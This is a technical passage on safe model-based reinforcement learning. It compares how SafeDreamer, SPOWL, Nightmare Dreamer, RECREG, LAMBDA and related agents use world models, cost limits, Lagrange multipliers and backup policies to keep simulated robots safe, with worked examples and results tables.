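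OSRP is less strict than Liu and colleagues' planner in two ways. When too few sequences are safe, its elites can include unsafe ones, provided their predicted cost is low. It also executes an action from a fresh draw that has not passed the safety test, whereas Liu and colleagues' planner returns a sequence it has checked. This second difference matters when, for example, half the elites pass a pillar safely on the left and half on the right, because the mean of the refitted distribution then leads straight into the pillar. Later rounds will usually settle on one side, and the agent replans after every action, so the problem should seldom last. Still, OSRP applies the limit to the sampled plans, which does not guarantee that the executed action meets it.

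### What a limit of 2 allows

The safety test in step 5 is

(C_H / H) · L < b,

where C_H is the total predicted cost over the planning horizon of H steps, L is the length of an episode and b is the cost limit. The planner discounts later costs slightly, but over 15 steps this changes the total by at most 5%. Dividing by H gives the average cost per step, and multiplying by L gives the cost of an episode that is as dangerous throughout as the imagined stretch. With H = 15, L = 1,000 and b = 2, a plan passes only if

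C_H < 2 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.03.

A plan with one certain unsafe step has a cost of 1, which scales to an episode cost of about 67, far above the limit of 2. Under that limit, the planner accepts plans with up to 0.03 expected unsafe steps, such as a 3% chance of a single one, so it can't schedule two unsafe steps per episode. Even the conventional limit of 25 would allow only 0.375 expected unsafe steps per plan, which still rules out a certain one. This helps explain how an agent with a limit of 2 can finish with an average cost well below 2. It would reach 2 only if it took the maximum accepted risk all the time, and it spends much of an episode in the open, where the risk is lower.

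The 0.03 figure depends on what L counts. Because SafeDreamer repeats each action for four simulator steps, an episode of 1,000 steps contains 250 decisions. Huang and colleagues define L as the episode length, and their test episodes last 1,000 steps, which supports 0.03. In their pseudocode, however, the training loop makes one decision per pass and runs L times, which suggests that L is 250 and the threshold is 2 × 15 / 250 = 0.12. OmniSafe, a safe reinforcement learning library that Huang and Ji helped to develop, contains a related planner that multiplies the average cost by 1,000. This favours 0.03, but OmniSafe is a different program and may treat repeated actions differently.

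If the cost of one decision is the sum over its four simulator steps, then 250 is the consistent value, and using 1,000 would make the test four times as strict as its stated limit. With either value, a plan fails if one of its steps is certain to be unsafe.

### Why a limit of zero stalls the planner

Setting the cost limit b to zero to obtain zero cost fails on image tasks, because SafeDreamer's cost head predicts a small positive cost even in safe places. Suppose it predicts 0.001 per step for a robot standing in the open. Over 15 steps this adds up to 0.015, which scales to an episode cost of 1 when the episode length L is 1,000. The plan exceeds a limit of zero but passes with a limit of 2.

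With a limit of zero, all 500 sequences exceed the limit in every round. The planner then chooses the sequences with the lowest predicted cost, regardless of reward. When the robot is in the open, the differences between predicted costs are mostly noise. One sequence may score 0.0148 and another 0.0150, and the planner chooses the first even if the second leads to the goal. Huang and colleagues describe planning under these conditions as overly conservative and unable to converge.

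The limit of 2 thus serves mainly as a small allowance for prediction errors. A cost head that predicted 0.002 per step in safe places would use up all of it, and the planner would stall as it does with a limit of zero. The test uses only the sum of prediction errors and real danger, so a smaller bias still reduces the real risk that the planner accepts. A bias of 0.001 per step, for example, uses up half of the 0.03 before the robot comes near a hazard. If the head instead predicted too little cost near hazards, the planner would accept more real risk than the limit suggests.

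A cost limit of zero works when the predicted cost can be exactly zero. Liu and colleagues use a classifier that labels each predicted state as safe or unsafe, so a harmless plan has a predicted cost of exactly 0. The same holds on tasks with sensor readings, where SafeDreamer bypasses its cost head and Huang and colleagues set the limit to zero. Their published test requires a cost strictly below the limit, which no plan could achieve at zero, so the program presumably also accepts a cost equal to the limit. Huang and colleagues also report that the version of SafeDreamer whose policy learns in advance can run with a limit of zero on some image tasks, though it needs more data. That version doesn't have to sort plans into safe and unsafe, which may be why small errors do not stop it.

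### Danger beyond the horizon

Accurate predictions would remove the need for an allowance, but OSRP would still count costs only within its planning horizon. With each action repeated four times, the 15 imagined steps cover about 60 simulator steps, or 6% of an episode. The reward score also includes the critic's estimate of everything that follows. Suppose a fast robot needs 20 decisions to stop, and a pillar lies 18 decisions ahead with the goal just behind it. All 15 imagined steps are safe, and the reward critic gives higher values to states closer to the goal. When the collision comes within the horizon, the robot can no longer brake in time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their planner may not reach zero cost when hazards must be detected further ahead than it plans.

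Huang and colleagues also tested MPC:sim, a baseline that runs the constrained cross-entropy search in the true simulator instead of a learned model, so it predicts the movement of every gremlin correctly. Like SafeDreamer, it plans 15 steps ahead and refines its plans over six rounds, but it has no critics. It still struggled to stay safe on PointButton1, which has moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the short horizon and the lack of a cost critic.

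The MPC:sim results show that exact prediction over a short stretch isn't enough to keep an agent safe, but they are weaker evidence that a cost critic is the missing piece. Because the simulator is slow, MPC:sim draws only 150 sequences per round, compared with SafeDreamer's 500, and may miss safe plans. It also lacks both a reward critic and a cost critic, so the missing cost critic isn't the only difference. Plain OSRP doesn't use a cost critic to choose its plans either. Huang and colleagues added one in OSRP-Lag, a variant that combines planning with a Lagrange multiplier, and found that this variant was more conservative than OSRP on the crowded PointGoal2.

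The limits of the search also affect how well the robot does its task. In PointPush1, the best technique is for the robot to wedge its head into a gap in the box and push. The SafeDreamer policy trained in advance learned to do this, but the planners had difficulty, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the small number and short length of the imagined sequences. On image tasks, the planners also get no candidate sequences from a trained policy. In PointButton1, however, OSRP earned more reward than the trained policy. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because OSRP predicts the obstacles' movement again at every decision.

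### Fixed limits over a short horizon

SPOWL, the agent without a decoder, plans only three steps ahead. Latyshev and colleagues chose this short horizon because long predictions are uncertain and planning time grows steeply with the number of steps. A cost critic estimates the cost beyond the third step. They first gave the planner a fixed cost limit, as in the constrained cross-entropy method, and tried two ways of measuring a plan's cost before settling on SPOWL's own method.

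The local measure adds up the predicted costs of the three steps and ignores the rest. The limits tested were 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A limit of 1 is very loose, since it allows one unsafe step in every three, or about 70 in an episode of 200 steps. With the local measure, the agent learned to collect reward quickly, partly because its early cost predictions were too optimistic, but it tended to detect danger too late. Only extremely small limits kept it safe, and they greatly reduced its reward. SafeDreamer's scaling rule with b = 2, three steps and an episode of 200 steps would give a limit of 0.03, between the two smallest values tested.

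The global measure adds the cost critic's estimate of all future cost. Latyshev and colleagues tried limits of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 25. With low limits the agent stagnated, and with higher ones violations rose steeply. The agent stagnated because the critic estimates cost under the current policy, which is unsafe early in training. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is unsafe on 5% of its steps has an expected future cost of about 5. If the limit is 1, nearly every plan fails, even harmless ones, because the estimate is based on the unsafe policy taking over after the third step. In the experiments, reward began to rise only once the average cost estimate had fallen below the limit.

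A cost critic lets the planner account for costs beyond its planning horizon, but it makes a fixed cost limit hard to choose. The same limit can block all exploration at the start of training and allow too much risk at the end.

### Limits that follow the policy

SPOWL replaces the fixed limit with one based on a cautious policy, which the agent trains alongside the planner. Before each action, the agent simulates several sequences of actions chosen by this policy. Their average predicted reward becomes the planner's minimum reward, and their average predicted cost becomes its cost limit. The planner keeps only sequences that meet both requirements. If more sequences pass than it needs, it takes those with the highest reward. If none pass, it uses the policy's own sequences.

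Suppose the policy's sequences have an average predicted reward of 5 and an average predicted cost of 0.30. A sequence with a reward of 6 and a cost of 0.25 passes, but one with a reward of 9 and a cost of 0.31 fails, because no amount of reward can make up for extra cost. As the policy becomes safer during training, its average cost falls, and so does the planner's limit.

The comparison should also make the planner less sensitive to the small errors that make a zero limit unworkable for SafeDreamer. If the cost networks predict 0.001 too much at every step, the error raises the candidates' costs and the limit equally, so the result does not change. Errors that differ between sequences do not cancel, so the planner can still accept a dangerous shortcut if the model underestimates the shortcut's cost more than it underestimates the cost of the policy's usual route.

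The resulting limit is relative to the policy, so while the policy is still unsafe, the planner accepts plans that are just as unsafe. Safety in absolute terms has to come from training the policy, for which Latyshev and colleagues set a strict cost limit of 0.1. In their experiments, the adaptive limit balanced exploration and safety better than the fixed limits did under either measure of cost.

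With a planning horizon of only three steps, SPOWL depends heavily on its estimates of future cost. It trains several cost critics on targets formed by averaging their estimates. When Latyshev and colleagues used the lowest estimate instead, the agent underestimated danger and committed dangerous violations. Using the highest made it overestimate future cost and produced worse solutions.

### Choosing between the plan and the policy

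Before acting, SPOWL also compares the plan's first action with the action the policy would choose, using its critics to estimate the future reward and future cost of each. It executes the planned action only if the estimated reward is at least as high and the estimated cost is no higher. Otherwise it follows the policy. This check uses no imagined steps, so errors that build up over a rollout do not affect it directly. However, it isn't fully independent of the planner, because the same critics also contribute to the plan's scores. If they underestimate the cost of a hazard, a bad plan can pass both the planning stage and this check.

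Latyshev and colleagues compared this switching with agents that always followed the plan or always followed the policy. The better choice depended on the task:

- In PointGoal1, planning alone earned reward quickly but, as mentioned earlier, with more violations during training.
- In DoggoGoal1, the agent that only followed its policy improved faster, and the planner caught up only near the end of training. The planner had fewer violations early on, but mainly because the robot could not yet walk in any direction.
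- In PointPush1, planning helped the agent avoid dangerous situations caused by pushing the box to a bad place, and switching earned clearly more than either method alone.

The PointPush1 result contrasts with the poor results of SafeDreamer's planners in the same task. SPOWL's planner starts with candidates from a trained policy, so it doesn't have to rely on random sampling to find a way to push the box. SPOWL also received sensor readings instead of images, so it is hard to say how much the policy's candidates contributed.

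Across the tasks, more than 60% of SPOWL's actions came from plans, which Latyshev and colleagues take as a sign that the plans are generally reliable. But this figure measures how often the critics rated the plan at least as highly as the policy, and it would also be high if the critics and the planner shared the same mistakes. SPOWL also earned more reward than both single-method agents on most tasks, which is better evidence because it reflects what the robot achieved.

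## Training cautious policies on imagined experience

SafeDreamer's planner imagines 45,000 steps before every decision, which is too slow for a robot that has to react immediately. Huang and colleagues therefore built another version, BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning with a Lagrange multiplier), which does all its imagining during training. A policy network is trained inside the world model, and when the robot acts, the network maps the current latent state directly to an action. BSRP-Lag has no planner to discard dangerous sequences, so it relies on the Lagrange multiplier during training to keep the policy within the cost limit.

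### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one that has two adjustable parts, the policy π and the multiplier λ:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(C(π) − b).

If a policy earns a reward of 10 but exceeds the cost limit b by 3, the expression equals 10 − 3λ, which falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy earns the same reward but stays 1.5 below the limit, the expression equals 10 + 1.5λ, which is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. The policy that does best under the least favourable λ is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the limit.

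In practice, training alternates between improving the policy slightly at the current λ and updating λ as usual, in proportion to C(π) − b. The current λ sets the minimum reward an action must add for each unit of cost it adds. With λ = 0.5, an action that adds one unit of cost is worth taking only if it adds at least half a unit of reward.

This rule reacts late. λ grows as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the policy comes back within the limit. The policy is then more cautious than necessary until λ falls, and by then λ may be so low that violations start again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe these oscillations and the violations they cause during training. They point out that the rule behaves like integral control, in which the correction depends on the running total of past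 errors.

The rule also needs an estimate of the policy's cost. BSRP-Lag gets this estimate from its world model.

### From imagined rollouts to returns

A training update in BSRP-Lag has four steps:

1. The agent draws stretches of past experience from its memory and encodes them as latent states.
2. Starting from these states, the policy chooses actions and the world model predicts what follows, for 15 steps, including the reward and cost at each step.
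3. The agent calculates a reward return and a cost return for every imagined state. These estimate all the reward and cost still to come.
4. It uses the returns to adjust the policy and the multiplier.

Because the rollouts start from stored situations, the policy can practise repeatedly from the moments just before a past collision without causing another in the real environment.

The returns in step 3 combine the imagined costs with the cost critic's estimates. Huang and colleagues use a standard formula called TD(λ), whose λ has nothing to do with the multiplier. Writing κ for it instead, the cost return of state sₜ is

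G(sₜ) = cₜ + γ [ (1 − κ) V(sₜ₊₁) + κ G(sₜ₊₁) ],

where cₜ is the predicted cost, V is the critic's estimate and γ is the discount factor. At the last imagined state, G equals V. With κ = 0, the formula would use one imagined cost and leave the rest to the critic. With κ = 1, it would use every imagined cost and consult the critic only at the end. SafeDreamer sets κ to 0.95, which leans towards the imagined costs.

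Suppose the robot hits a vase at the third state of a rollout, while the critic is still untrained and predicts zero everywhere. The third state's return is 1, the second's is about 0.95 and the first's is about 0.90. The collision raises the earlier states' returns immediately, whereas with κ = 0 both would stay at zero until the critic learned to predict it.

Once trained, the critic can also estimate costs beyond the 15 steps. With SafeDreamer's discount factor of 0.997, a cost 250 decisions ahead, the length of a whole episode, counts for 47% of its full value. The plain planner, OSRP, counts only the costs within its horizon.

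The cost limit of 2 applies to a different quantity here than in the planner. OSRP scales a plan's average cost up to a whole episode before comparing it with the limit. For BSRP-Lag, Huang and colleagues compare the limit with the sum of the cost returns from all the imagined steps. A collision late in the rollout is counted many times in this sum, because it raises the return of every state before it. If the 15 returns are roughly equal, a limit of 2 on their sum allows each only about 0.13, so the constraint is much stricter than it looks. Huang and colleagues report that summing the returns, rather than averaging them, brought the policy closer to zero cost.

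### The augmented Lagrangian penalty

An ordinary Lagrangian method would now charge the policy λΔ, where Δ is the predicted cost minus the limit. BSRP-Lag uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term with its own weight μ. The penalty Ψ and the new multiplier are

- Ψ = λΔ + (μ/2)Δ² and λ ← λ + μΔ, if λ + μΔ is at least zero
- Ψ = −λ²/(2μ) and λ ← 0 otherwise.

The table shows four updates with a cost limit of 2, a penalty weight μ of 1 and SafeDreamer's initial multiplier of 0.01. The model predicts a cost of 5 for the first update and, as the policy becomes more cautious, 0.5 for each of the other three.

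| Update | Predicted cost | Δ | λ before | Penalty Ψ | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.01 | 4.53 | 3.01 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 3.01 | −3.39 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.51 | −1.14 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.01 | −0.00005 | 0 |

The policy's update depends on how steeply the penalty rises with predicted cost. That slope is λ + μΔ, which equals the new multiplier, so in the first update it is 3.01. An ordinary Lagrangian method would use the old multiplier of 0.01 in that update and raise it only afterwards, so the squared term removes part of the delay. Some delay remains when the cost falls. In the second update, the slope is still 1.51 even though the predicted cost is well below the limit. By the fourth, the slope is zero, and the policy trains on reward alone until the predicted cost exceeds 2 again.

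SafeDreamer's multiplier may change much more slowly than this. The published formula keeps μ at 1 or above, but the initial value in the list of settings appears to be one millionth, which the formula would overwrite at the first update. If the program actually keeps μ near one millionth, a predicted cost of 5 raises the multiplier from 0.01 to only 0.010003, and reaching 3 would take about a million such updates.

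The published loss for the policy, Equation 7 in the SafeDreamer paper, needs correcting too. Huang and colleagues explain that training maximises the reward return and the entropy (the randomness of the policy's actions, which keeps it exploring) and minimises cost. That corresponds to

L = −Σₜ [ Rₜ + η Hₜ − Ψₜ ],

where Rₜ is the reward return, Hₜ the entropy and η its weight. The printed equation has no brackets. If the leading minus sign covered only the reward, minimising the loss would reduce exploration and drive the cost penalty up. The entropy and the penalty also depend on the time step, so they belong inside the sum, and with brackets every sign agrees with the explanation. A related agent, Nightmare Dreamer, uses the same signs in its losses for reward, entropy and cost.

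The equation has another problem that brackets do not fix. It puts both returns inside the stop-gradient operator, which treats them as constants. Read literally, the equation would give reward and cost no influence on the policy. Huang and colleagues write that they train the policy by backpropagating through the returns, so the operator can't apply as the equation shows.

### A multiplier inside the planner

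OSRP-Lag combines the multiplier λ with online planning. Like OSRP, it first looks for action sequences whose predicted cost over the horizon passes the safety test. OSRP then ranks those sequences by reward score, while OSRP-Lag first subtracts λ times the cost return, which includes the cost critic's estimate of costs after the horizon.

For example, two sequences might both pass the test. The first leads towards a cluster of pillars and has a reward score of 10.2 and a cost return of 4. The second leads into the open and has a reward score of 10.0 and a cost return of 0.1. OSRP selects the first. With λ at 0.1, the highest value Huang and colleagues allow, OSRP-Lag values the first at 9.8 and the second at 9.99, so it selects the second.

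OSRP-Lag sets λ with the PID method of Stooke and colleagues, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. After an episode with cost J, the terms are as follows:

- The proportional term P is J − b, the current excess over the limit.
- The integral term I is the running total of those excesses, and never falls below zero.
- The derivative term D is the rise in cost since the previous episode, or zero if the cost has fallen.

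The new multiplier is 0.1P + 0.01I + 0.01D, held between 0 and 0.1. The integral term alone would give the ordinary method, which reacts late. The proportional term responds as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term responds when the cost starts to rise, which can be before it crosses the limit. Stooke and colleagues report that the two added terms damp the oscillations and that their agents set the state of the art on Safety Gym at the time.

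The SafeDreamer paper's formula for the integral term adds D to the running total, which is almost certainly a misprint for P. Stooke and colleagues equate integral control with the traditional update, which accumulates the excess over the limit. The printed formula also takes the larger of zero and the new total, which would be unnecessary if D were correct, because D is never negative and the total could never fall.

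The mistake would matter if the program also contained it. If an agent's episode cost alternated between 0 and 2, it would never exceed a limit of 2, and the correct rule would keep the running total at zero. The printed rule would instead add 2 to the total each time the cost rose from 0 to 2. After 15 such rises the total would be 30, and λ would stay at its maximum of 0.1 whatever the agent did, in effect giving OSRP-Lag a fixed penalty.

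BSRP-Lag and OSRP-Lag also use different costs to adjust their multipliers. BSRP-Lag uses predicted costs, so if the model fails to predict a type of hazard, the multiplier can fall to zero while the robot keeps colliding. OSRP-Lag uses costs from real episodes, so its multiplier rises after real collisions even if the model did not predict them. However, a higher multiplier helps only where the model predicts some difference in cost between the plans.

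### Where training beats planning

The trained policy, BSRP-Lag, outperformed the planners at pushing the box in PointPush1 but earned less reward than OSRP in PointButton1, which has moving gremlins. Huang and colleagues conclude that background training may suit static environments that require precise movements.

This is plausible because a policy network keeps what it learns and can improve a technique over thousands of updates, while the planner restarts its search at every decision. However, one task on each side is little evidence, and the tasks differ in more than movement.

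On MetaDrive, a driving simulator in which collisions and leaving the road incur cost, BSRP-Lag learned to stop when the traffic ahead was dense and to move on when it thinned out. After 4 million training steps, it reached its destination in all ten test drives, with an average episode cost of 2.2. PPO trained on a reward that penalized unsafe events arrived 72% of the time, at a cost of 14.1. Huang and colleagues trained and tested both agents on the same road, with other vehicles in new positions each time.

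### Forerunners

MBPPO-Lag, by Jayant and Bhatnagar, was one of two agents published in 2022 that each had part of this design. It trained its policy on imagined experience with a Lagrange multiplier. Its model was an ensemble of separately trained networks and worked only with sensor readings. Huang and colleagues tested a version with eight networks and found that its reward stopped rising once its cost had fallen to a fairly low level.

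Safe SLAC, published by Hogewind and colleagues in 2022, learned a latent model from camera images and combined it with a Lagrange multiplier. It used the model only to turn images into compact states, not to generate imagined rollouts, so its policy had to learn about danger from real experience. When Huang and colleagues lowered its cost limit from 25 to 2 to match their own, its cost levelled off above the new limit. LAMBDA, from the same year, also worked from images but trained on imagined rollouts. SafeDreamer takes its augmented Lagrangian from LAMBDA.

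### Handing over to a backup policy

All these agents train one policy to balance reward against cost, and the multiplier gives cost the same weight in every situation. A weight high enough to keep the robot away from pillars may also make it overly cautious in open space. Another family of agents trains two policies, one for the task and one for safety, and uses the world model to choose which one acts.

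The idea comes from shielding, in which a separate program checks each action an agent proposes and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. Classical shields need a formal description of the environment in advance. Approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), an earlier method by Goodall and Belardinelli, uses a learned world model instead. It adds a cost output to the model, simulates the near future in latent space, and switches to the backup policy if a violation looks too likely.

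*Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of the switch. Before each action, the agent simulates following its task policy for a fixed number of steps. If the predicted costs add up to more than a safety budget, the safe policy chooses the action. Otherwise, the task policy does.

A safe policy trained only to avoid cost could simply stop the robot in front of an obstacle. The robot would then stay there forever, because the task policy would keep failing the check. Oseni and colleagues therefore also train the safe policy to imitate the task policy, so that it pursues reward indirectly. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell from a state and an action which policy chose the action. The safe policy's loss falls when the discriminator misclassifies its actions as the task policy's. The loss also falls when predicted cost falls, with a weight set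 by a Lagrange multiplier. The printed update for this multiplier has a sign error, since it lowers the multiplier when cost exceeds its limit.

Oseni and colleagues report that Nightmare Dreamer commits almost no violations and earns reward comparable to that of model-free agents after as little as a twentieth of the training steps. Their evidence is narrow, with results only for the Point and Car robots on Circle1, where the robot earns reward for circling and incurs cost when it crosses a fixed boundary. They compare Nightmare Dreamer only with model-free agents, so its advantage could come from its world model rather than its two policies. They criticise SafeDreamer's planner for its heavy computation but do not test against SafeDreamer.

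### RECREG's recovery check

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead uses the world model to check whether the backup policy could still keep the agent safe after the task policy's next action.

Suppose a robot is 20 steps from hitting a wall and needs only five to stop. Nightmare Dreamer switches to the safe policy as soon as the predicted collision falls within its horizon. RECREG predicts what would happen if the robot took one more step and then braked, and it lets the robot drive on until that would end in a collision. This gives the task policy more freedom, but it depends on the backup policy being able to brake and on the model correctly predicting that it can.

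The deep learning version of RECREG uses DreamerV3's world model with a cost head. For each decision it does the following:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model imagines 512 rollouts, 30 steps long on Safety Gym, that begin with this action and continue with the backup policy.
3. The agent takes the highest predicted cost in each rollout and averages these values to estimate the probability of a violation.
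4. If the estimate is above 0.01, the backup policy chooses the action. Otherwise the agent carries out the proposed one.

Each decision requires 15,360 imagined steps, about a third of what SafeDreamer's planner needs. Training takes roughly twice as long as with plain DreamerV3.

Goodall and Belardinelli want to keep the probability of any violation in an episode below a chosen value ε, which is a stronger kind of safety than a limit on average cost. They prove that the check can achieve this for any task policy, provided that the backup policy is safe enough from the starting state and the check is correct. The proof divides ε into small allowances, one for each step. At the last step where the task policy acts, the check has confirmed that the risk of everything that follows, with the backup policy acting, is below that step's allowance. Each earlier step adds no more than its own allowance,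 so the total risk is at most ε.

The deep learning version lacks this guarantee. It allows a risk of 0.01 at every step, which adds up to 10 over the 1,000 steps of a Safety Gym episode. This sets no limit, since a probability can't exceed 1. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that choosing the allowance freely gives up the guarantee. Keeping it would be difficult, because holding the risk to 5% per episode with equal allowances would require an allowance of 0.00005 per step, and a single violation among 512 rollouts already gives an estimate of about 0.002. The agent could therefore accept an action only if no rollout contained a violation, and even that would not establish a risk as small as 0.00005.

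RECREG's simpler experiments show how much depends on the model. In small environments where a table can list every state, Goodall and Belardinelli tested one version that knows the true dynamics, one that estimates them from experience and one that learns the risk of each action directly, without a model. On MiniPacman, a small maze game, they required 99% of episodes to be free of violations:

| Version of RECREG | Return | Episodes without violations |
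|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0.995 | 99.7% |
| Estimated dynamics | 0.063 | 98.4% |
| No model | 0.912 | 89.4% |

The agent was safe and successful with the true dynamics, but with estimated dynamics it came close to the required safety and achieved almost nothing. The differences were much smaller on the three other tasks that all versions attempted. Goodall and Belardinelli say that deviations from the required safety occur mainly in larger environments, where estimation and exploration are harder. The comparison does not isolate the effect of prediction, because the version with the true dynamics also calculates the best backup policy in advance, while the others learn theirs.

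### Lower violations, lower returns

Goodall and Belardinelli used Safety Gym to compare RECREG with AMBS, plain DreamerV3 and a DreamerV3 agent that uses an augmented Lagrangian. All four learned from camera images. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Task | Measure | DreamerV3 | Augmented Lagrangian | AMBS | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Return | 22.2 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
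| | Violation rate | 0.0562 | 0.0111 | 0.0038 | 0.0050 |
| PointGoal2 | Return | 20.6 | 12.7 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| | Violation rate | 0.188 | 0.0337 | 0.0126 | 0.0213 |
| CarGoal1 | Return | 17.4 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| | Violation rate | 0.0836 | 0.0444 | 0.0055 | 0.0037 |

RECREG cut violations by about 90% or more compared with DreamerV3. It kept 78% of DreamerV3's return on PointGoal1, but only 38% on the crowded PointGoal2 and 43% on CarGoal1. Across the four agents, fewer violations always came with lower return on both Point tasks. The only exception on CarGoal1 was that RECREG did slightly better than AMBS on both measures, though by far less than the variation between runs. Goodall and Belardinelli call the two methods "almost inseparable".

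If the violation rate counts unsafe steps, RECREG's 0.0050 on PointGoal1 corresponds to five unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, which is above SafeDreamer's limit of 2. The augmented Lagrangian agent uses the same kind of penalty as BSRP-Lag, but it has different settings and only a front camera, while Huang and colleagues gave their agent front and rear views. Its results therefore can't substitute for SafeDreamer's in this comparison.

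All four agents have the same type of world model, so the table mainly shows the effect of using similar predictions more or less cautiously. It can't show whether more accurate predictions would both raise return and lower violations. Some of the lost return may also come from how RECREG trains its task policy. In the small environments, the task policy learns that a rejected action is worth nothing, so it stops proposing it. The published procedure for the deep learning version has no such step and trains the task policy on reward alone. The task policy could keep steering towards a hazard while the backup policy keeps turning the robot away, and the robot would lose time at every obstacle.

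The tradeoff was absent in Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. Under a safety rule that required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, RECREG had 86% fewer violations than plain DreamerV3 and an average score of 2,700, compared with 2,440 for DreamerV3. Under a second rule, which forbade running out of oxygen, being hit by enemies, or surfacing without a diver, RECREG scored 3,140 and had 16% fewer violations. Scores varied so much between runs that RECREG's lead is uncertain, but there is no sign that safety lowered them. Goodall and Belardinelli note that the second rule closely matches good play. A submarine that avoids enemies survives to rescue more divers, whereas a robot on PointGoal2 that avoids every hazard has to take a longer route to its goal.

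## Model errors and hazards the agent cannot see

SafeDreamer's planner, its trained policy and RECREG's recovery check all depend on costs that a world model predicts. The model may predict the wrong cost from an observation that contains all the information it needs, or the observation may not show the hazard at all. More experience can correct the first kind of error, but more camera footage won't help an agent tell a hot pan from a cold one if they look the same.

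### How errors grow over an imagined rollout

A world model uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction, so an early mistake carries over into every later step. Suppose a model misplaces the robot by 2 cm at each step. The total error after 15 steps depends on how the individual errors combine:

| How the errors combine | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 15 steps |
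|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2 cm | 4 cm | 8 cm |
| Always the same direction | 2 cm | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| Same direction, and existing error grows by 10% per step | 2 cm | 12 cm | 64 cm |

Errors in the same direction add up, while random errors partly cancel. The total error grows even faster when one error makes the next one worse. For example, a slightly wrong heading takes the imagined robot further off course the longer it drives. An error of 64 cm can easily move a predicted path from one side of a vase to the other.

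Real errors are less regular than this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that a model's accuracy varies across situations and that errors grow mainly when a rollout leaves the situations the model was trained on. Replanning from new observations limits the effect of these errors, but a policy trained on imagined rollouts gets no such correction while it learns, and the model's errors can persist in its behavior.

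### Why optimisation favours underrated danger

A planner selects plans by their estimated cost, so even errors that average out to zero can mislead it. Suppose all 500 of SafeDreamer's candidate plans have a true expected cost of 0.10, more than three times the 0.03 that a limit of 2 allows, and the model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03. About five plans will then appear safe. The planner chooses among those five, and the model has underestimated the cost of all of them. With 5,000 such plans, about 49 would appear safe.

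Policy training has the same weakness, since it reinforces whatever behaviour scores well in the model. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters for testing, because a model whose confidence is accurate on average may still be overconfident about the plans the agent selects.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two regions, but the training data did not show the car entering one of them. When the model simulated the car driving into that region, the next predicted image showed it somewhere safe, as if it had teleported. A planner using this model would find a shortcut through the forbidden region.

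### LAMBDA's optimism and pessimism

One remedy is to make forecasts with several models and use the worst one. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea in an algorithm called LAMBDA. LAMBDA keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the network weights that fit the data, instead of a single best set of weights. It approximates this distribution by tracking how the weights move during training and fitting a normal distribution to them. This takes less memory and computation than training several networks separately.

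For each update of the policy, LAMBDA does the following:

1. It draws five sets of weights from the posterior, which gives five slightly different world models.
2. Each model imagines 15 steps from the same starting state, with the same policy choosing the actions.
3. Reward and cost critics extend each rollout beyond its last step, which gives five estimates of reward and five of cost.
4. LAMBDA trains the policy on the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate, which may come from different models.

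In symbols, the agent tries to

maximise over π: max J(π, p), subject to max C(π, p) ≤ b,

where both inner maxima run over the plausible models p. Suppose the five models predict costs of 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 under a limit of 25. Their average is 17.4, which would satisfy the constraint, but LAMBDA uses 30 and makes the policy more cautious. Optimism about reward serves a different purpose. It draws the agent to places where one of the models predicts a high reward, so the agent explores instead of avoiding everything uncertain. As the agent collects data there, the models should come to agree, and both the optimism and the pessimism fade.

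As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks, using images from the robot's own camera and a cost limit of 25. They trained it for 1 or 2 million steps, depending on the task.

| Task | Return | Return relative to unconstrained PPO | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 1.08 | 11.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 0.90 | 9.1 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 1.28 | 23.1 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 21.4 |
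| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 0.29 | 21.7 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 5.40 | 11.4 |

LAMBDA was the only agent in the comparison to stay within the cost limit on all six tasks. CPO exceeded it on every task, TRPO-Lagrangian on three and PPO-Lagrangian on two. LAMBDA's return averaged 1.53 times PPO's, but DoggoGoal1 raises this average a lot because PPO's return there was only about 1.1. Without that task, the average is 0.75 times PPO's. LAMBDA's costs were also far from zero, at 9 to 23 per episode.

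To test the use of several models, As and colleagues trained a version of LAMBDA that averaged the five forecasts. LAMBDA generally found safer policies with higher rewards than the averaging version, which failed to solve PointButton1. Averaging removed both optimism and pessimism, so the test does not show how much each contributed.

Taking the worst of five forecasts helps only if at least one of them predicts the danger. If each model independently had a 50% chance of underestimating a hazard, all five would do so only about 3% of the time. But LAMBDA's five models come from one training run on the same data, so if the robot has never encountered a hazard, all five may well miss it.

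### Treating ignorance as a hazard

Seo and colleagues deal with this problem by treating the model's uncertainty as a danger in itself. Their system, UNISafe, is a safety filter, a kind of shield that works with any task policy. It learns a value for each latent state, roughly the smallest safety margin the robot would have from then on if it did its best to avoid failure. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. If the task policy proposes an action that leads to a state whose value is too low, a fallback policy takes over.

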